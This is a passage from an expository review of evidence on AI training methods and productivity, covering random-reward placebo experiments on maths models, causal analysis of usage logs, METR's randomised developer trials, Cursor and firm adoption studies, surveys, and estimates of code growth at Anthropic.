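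The test problems were new, so these gains also can't come entirely from memorised answers. But the later checkpoint had trained on task-focused data, which can be interpreted as training on the test task. That training may have produced behaviours that random rewards could strengthen.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, so the model had no problems to solve. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy never exceeded 23%. A model can't learn mathematics from meaningless questions and random rewards, so the training must have made it better at using abilities it already had. Mao and colleagues accept that the improvement could be superficial. For example, the model might only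 have become more reliable at producing answers.

### What remains disputed

The best general explanation now seems to be that training amplifies existing behaviour. This fits the prompting experiment with Python, the difference between the two OLMo checkpoints and the results with meaningless questions. It is also compatible with contamination, because recalling a memorised solution is one of the behaviours training can amplify. Amplification and contamination probably both played a part for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, but nobody has convincingly measured how much each contributed.

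The role of clipping and the reliability of the effect are both unresolved. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Mao and colleagues used random rewards to train 12 OLMo-2 checkpoints taken from the later stage of training, and the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Only three gained more than 10 points. With so much variation, studies that use a few runs each could easily reach opposite conclusions.

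A more decisive experiment would train several model families on random rewards, both with and without clipping, and repeat each setup many times. It would then test the models on two sets of problems of the same kind and difficulty, one published before the models and one after.

### Choosing a placebo for a training method

Researchers should run the placebo on more than one model family, because its effect can differ greatly between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new reward adds 20 points to a Qwen model and 6 to a Llama model, while random rewards add 18 and 0. The information in the new reward then accounts for only 2 of Qwen's points but all 6 of Llama's. A researcher who ran the placebo only on Llama would see no gain from random rewards and might credit that information with all 20 of Qwen's points. Gupta and Joshi (2026) found in *Checking the Checkers* that 44 of 46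 studies that trained a model with automatic rewards used a Qwen model, so random rewards might reproduce part of many published gains.

The placebo also needs a benchmark newer than the base model's training data, so that training can't raise the score by helping the model recall leaked answers. This cutoff applies even if someone fine-tuned the model much later. The benchmark should have far more than 30 questions, or the difference between the real method and the placebo will be hard to tell from chance.

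Bots and colleagues advise researchers to decide in advance what will count as a null result. For a training method, this could mean choosing the number of runs and the largest placebo gain they would treat as negligible. Otherwise, researchers can easily dismiss an unwelcome placebo result as a fluke.

The right placebo depends on what the inventors think makes the method work. If they credit a better reward, random rewards are a suitable placebo. If they credit a filter that selects better training data, the placebo could be a random sample of the same size from the same source. For a new prompt, it could be irrelevant text of the same length. Shao and colleagues tried a similar prompt of meaningless placeholder text, which considerably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score.

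## Do usage logs and workplace data show which AI tools work better?

A company choosing between finished AI tools can use logs of what its staff asked each model and how they rated the answers. These logs can be enormous, but users choose a model for reasons that also affect its ratings. A reader who likes short summaries may pick a model known for them and then rate it highly. A programmer may save the hardest bugs for the most expensive model, which then fails more often. Differences in average ratings therefore reflect differences in users and tasks as well as in models.

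### Adding a small experiment to a large log

A company could avoid this confounding by assigning models to users at random. But that disrupts people's work, so such experiments tend to be small. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how to get more out of a small experiment by asking two questions separately: what each model would have answered, and how people would have scored that answer. Researchers can answer the first by replaying the models on stored prompts, which requires no users. They answer the second with the experiment, in which chance decided who saw which model's answers. The result is:

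value of model a on prompt x = average of r(x, m) over the answers m that model a gives to x

Here r(x, m) is the average score that people in the experiment gave to answer m. Averaging r over prompts gives the score the model would get if everyone used it. Few answers are identical, so researchers estimate r with a formula that predicts scores from features of the text.

The proof assumes that the replayed models behave as they do in real use, that the experiment covers the same kinds of prompts and answers, and that people score an answer the same way in the experiment as outside it. It also assumes that the model affects the score only through its answer, which resembles the exclusion restriction for an instrumental variable. This last assumption would fail if users scored answers more leniently because they came from a famous model.

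Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a company's users are experts and half are novices. Model A gives a good answer 80% of the time and model B 60%. Novices score good answers 90 and poor ones 70, while experts score them 60 and 40. Experts choose model A 80% of the time, and novices choose model B 80% of the time. In the log, model A averages 62 and model B 76, because most of A's ratings come from experts, who give lower scores.

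In the experiment, experts and novices are equally likely to see each answer, so good answers average 75 and poor ones 55. Combining these scores with the replayed answers gives:

model A: 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 55 = 71

model B: 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 55 = 67

Even after replay has shown how often each model answers well, the log's average scores understate the difference between good and poor answers. Experts give lower scores and mostly use the better model, so they make up 54% of the people who rate good answers in the log but only 40% of those who rate poor ones. This lowers the average for good answers, 73.7, more than the average for poor ones, 58.

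| Method | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratings in the log | 62 | 76 | −14 |
| Replay, with scores from the log | 70.6 | 67.4 | 3.1 |
| Replay, with scores from the experiment | 71 | 67 | 4 |

A larger log would not correct the bias in either of the first two rows. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, 100,000 ratings of each model would give the 14-point gap a standard error of 0.09 points, even though the gap is 18 points from the true difference. An experiment with 100 ratings of each model would not have this bias, but a simple comparison of its averages would have a standard error of 2.8 points.

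The log can still reduce that noise. One method fits a single scoring formula to both sources by minimising:

(1 − λ) × error in the experiment + λ × error in the log

Researchers choose the λ that best predicts experimental scores they have held back. A higher λ reduces noise but adds more of the log's bias. Researchers need the experiment to tell whether the reduction in noise outweighs the added bias, because they can't detect the bias from the log alone.

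Jin and Syrgkanis tested several such methods on news summaries from 20 models. For each method, they measured how far the summaries from its recommended models scored below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 randomised ratings and 2,000 logged ones, the shortfall was 0.0128 for the best method that used the log and 0.0170 for the randomised ratings alone. With 200 randomised ratings, using only those ratings did slightly better than any method that used the log.

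These differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them. When the log was ten times larger, the shortfall from using the experiment alone fell from 0.0170 to 0.0140, even though that method ignores the log. Jin and Syrgkanis simulated both the users' choices and the experiment from stored answers, so their tests can't show whether the assumptions hold for real users.

### Why long conversations are harder

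The method also assumes that users influence the answer only through the stored prompt. This is reasonable for a single question, but in a long conversation each new message depends on the model's earlier replies and on the user's skill. An expert may get a better final answer by noticing a mistake in the first reply and asking for a correction, while a novice may miss the mistake. If researchers replayed the expert's messages with another model, the request for a correction might refer to a mistake that the new model never made. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore limit their result to single exchanges.

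This leaves out a lot of professional use, such as a programmer directing an AI agent for hours. Having people do real tasks with and without AI can directly test whether it helps with such work.

### A randomised trial of experienced developers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

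Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed AI had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The raw difference was larger, at 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this using the developers' forecasts, which are a safe control variable because developers made them before they knew whether they could use AI.

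Screen recordings show that developers used AI on about 84% of the tasks where it was allowed. If permission to use AI didn't affect how long the rest took, the same calculation as for the draft lottery gives a slowdown of 19 ÷ 0.84, or about 23%, on the tasks where they used it.

The trial also shows how much the choice of outcome matters. When developers used AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast a task would take. A study that counted lines would have reported a large productivity gain from the same tasks.

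Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, which probably made it harder for AI to help. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that the effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, repeated trials could plausibly find anything from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, even without further AI progress. The trial is fairly good evidence about these 16 developers but much weaker evidence about others.

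### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the estimates in February but described them as an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. The table shows how much longer or shorter tasks took when developers could use AI.

| Developers | Change in task time | Confidence interval |
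|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The main problem was that a growing number of developers refused to do half of their work without AI. If these developers benefit most from AI, leaving them out makes the estimated average benefit too small.

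The developers who took part also chose their tasks selectively. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 100 tasks that each take 10 hours without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer holds back from a randomized trial 30 of the tasks on which AI would help, the remaining 70 take an average of 8.6 hours with AI, and the measured saving is only 14%. This estimate is correct for those 70 tasks, because the developer selected them before the random assignment, but it is too low for all 100.

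Selection after the assignment is worse, because it makes the two groups of tasks different. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI has no effect, and that half the tasks in each group take 2 hours and half take 10. Both groups would average 6 hours if every task were finished. If developers abandon half of the long tasks in the group without AI, the finished tasks in that group average 4.7 hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 29% longer. Completion is a collider here, because the assignment and the length of the task both affect it. If developers mostly abandoned short, tedious tasks instead, AI would appear to speed up work. METR considered unfinished tasks a smaller problem than refusals and withheld tasks.

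METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to give up AI and would make the benefit look smaller still. Because the pay, the participants and the tools all changed between the two trials, the difference between +19% and −18% doesn't measure how much the tools improved. Comparing only the ten developers who took part in both trials would remove differences between people, but not changes in which tasks they submitted.

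Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running. If they counted the waiting time, work with AI would look slower than it was, and if they forgot the time they spent checking on the agent, it would look faster. Some said the quality of their work differed with AI, for example in how many tests they wrote, which a measure of time doesn't capture.

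METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its new estimates were probably too low. This is reasonable, because the two largest biases both make the benefit look smaller than it was. But we can't tell from this how large the benefit was, and chance could have made the estimates too high.

METR considered assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had AI and worked on the same task. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed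 about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Participants in the pilot didn't have to give up AI and couldn't choose their task, so the two main forms of selection should be much weaker. But the pilot compared two models with each other, so it can't show how much either one helps compared with no AI. It also covered only one task, which had an easily measured goal, and the newer model's advantage may be smaller on work where progress is harder to measure.

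### What happens when projects and firms adopt AI

Developers who won't give up AI for an experiment still leave records of when they started using it. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) identified 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, using the date a Cursor configuration file first appeared. They used difference-in-differences to compare these projects with 1,380 similarly active projects that had not adopted it.

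Over the whole period after adoption, projects added 29% more lines of code than they otherwise would have, but the number of commits (saved sets of changes) did not rise significantly. Almost all of the gain came in the first two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and these signs of lower quality lasted longer than the gain.

He and colleagues found that complex code slows later work, but estimated that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain from Cursor. They also think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. In support of this, projects still produced more code in months when someone edited the Cursor configuration. But people may be more likely to edit those files in busy months, which would confound this comparison.

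The adopters and the comparison projects followed similar trends before adoption. This makes it less likely that a gradual change explains the results, but it can't rule out a cause that appears at the same time as Cursor. For example, a developer who is about to build a large new feature may install Cursor to help build it, and the feature would then account for part of the burst of code. The trend test by He and colleagues excluded the month just before adoption because developers might already have been trying Cursor, so it would also miss a change that began that month.

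They acknowledge that developers' expertise and team practices could affect both adoption and later results. Their analysis also adjusts for each project's size and number of contributors in the months after adoption, but Cursor may affect both, which would make them mediators. Many of the comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the estimates show the effect of adding Cursor to whatever developers already used.

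Companies may behave differently from volunteers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They compared firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all, and measured both the code engineers wrote and the work firms finished.

Simple coding assistants had small effects, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant. AI agents increased lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests (changes submitted for review) by 23%. But the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly with either kind of tool. For agents, the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute much of the difference to code review, which took longer and led to more revisions after firms adopted agents. They found no sign that firms were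 completing fewer but larger tasks.

Their comparison also assumes parallel trends. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long legal and security approval takes, which plausibly has little to do with a firm's growth. This argument is more convincing for the length of the approval process than for the decision to start it. For example, a new head of engineering might buy AI agents and tighten code review in the same month, and the slower reviews would then look like an effect of the agents.

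### What users believe and what they would have done

Surveys can cover more people than trials, as well as types of work that nobody has tested. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable.

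Speed-ups can overstate the value gained because people take on new tasks when AI makes them faster to do. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive chart that would have taken ten hours by hand. That looks like a tenfold speed-up, but without AI the researcher would never have built the chart. If the chart is worth no more than an ordinary hour of work, the researcher has gained nothing by using AI.

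Usage-data estimates of time saved have the same problem. The research group Epoch AI used language models to judge how long engineers' AI-assisted work would have taken without AI. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) discusses another estimate, based on chatbot transcripts, that Claude reduced task time by 80%. Under a standard economic assumption, that would raise output by around 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high, because the savings come from the questions people brought to Claude and may not apply to similar work they did without it. This is selection bias, since people are more likely to consult a chatbot when they expect it to help.

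The survey has selection bias, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had overestimated the benefit by about 40 percentage points. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of 10 times or more in at least two answers. It could see public results from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. Respondents' median estimate was a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, around when the first trial found a slowdown, but the trial studied different people and measured time instead of value.

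### What eight times as much code implies

The largest reported increase comes from inside an AI company. Anthropic said that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day into its shared codebase as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a standard economic formula to estimate what this meant for research:

gain in a researcher's output = M^β

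M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is √8, or about 2.8 times. The gain hardly changes if researchers can replace other work with code more or less easily than the formula assumes. It depends much more on β, which Kwa describes as very uncertain. The formula gives a gain of 1.9 times if coding took up 30% of researchers' time and 4.3 times if 70%.

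The calculation also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing the 8-fold increase by 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, for which the formula gives a gain of about 2.1. Researchers may also write more code that is barely useful, or write more because it has become more fun.

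Kwa thinks wordier code can't explain most of the increase. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output was only 2.5 times the earlier level, and output then more than tripled in the next six months. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with the analysis.

This before-and-after comparison has no untreated group, so it counts the whole increase as an effect of AI. Anthropic's staff, projects and software also changed after 2024, and any of these changes could have affected how much code each person merged. Kwa considers only one such change, in who counts as a contributor, and thinks it is unlikely to matter much.

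The firm data allow a rough check of the formula. Chen and Stratton found a 30% increase in code, for which the formula predicts a gain of 14% if β is 0.5. This is slightly more than the 12% that their data rule out. A β of 0.3 would give 8%, which is compatible with the data. So the formula could be about right for ordinary firms, but only if coding is less than half of the job or some of the extra code has little value.

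### Where the evidence agrees

The studies agree most clearly that AI increases the amount of code more than the amount of finished work. In METR's first trial, developers using AI wrote more code but took longer. Projects that adopted Cursor added more lines without significantly more commits, and firms that adopted agents wrote more code without completing significantly more tasks. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* similarly reports that developers using AI wrote much more code but their releases of new software did not increase as much. These studies have different weaknesses, so a single confounder is unlikely to explain all their results.

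There is also fairly good evidence that people overestimate how much time AI saves them, but the only direct comparison with measured times comes from the 16 developers in the first trial. The second trial, the survey and the growth in merged code all suggest that AI became more useful between early 2025 and mid-2026. However, missing participants, optimistic answers and wordier code could each distort the size of the change, which weakens this evidence. The pilot with a fixed task provides the cleanest evidence of improvement, but it covers only one task.

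Records inside AI companies could settle more of this question, but outsiders rarely see them. Anthropic gave METR extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to combine it.
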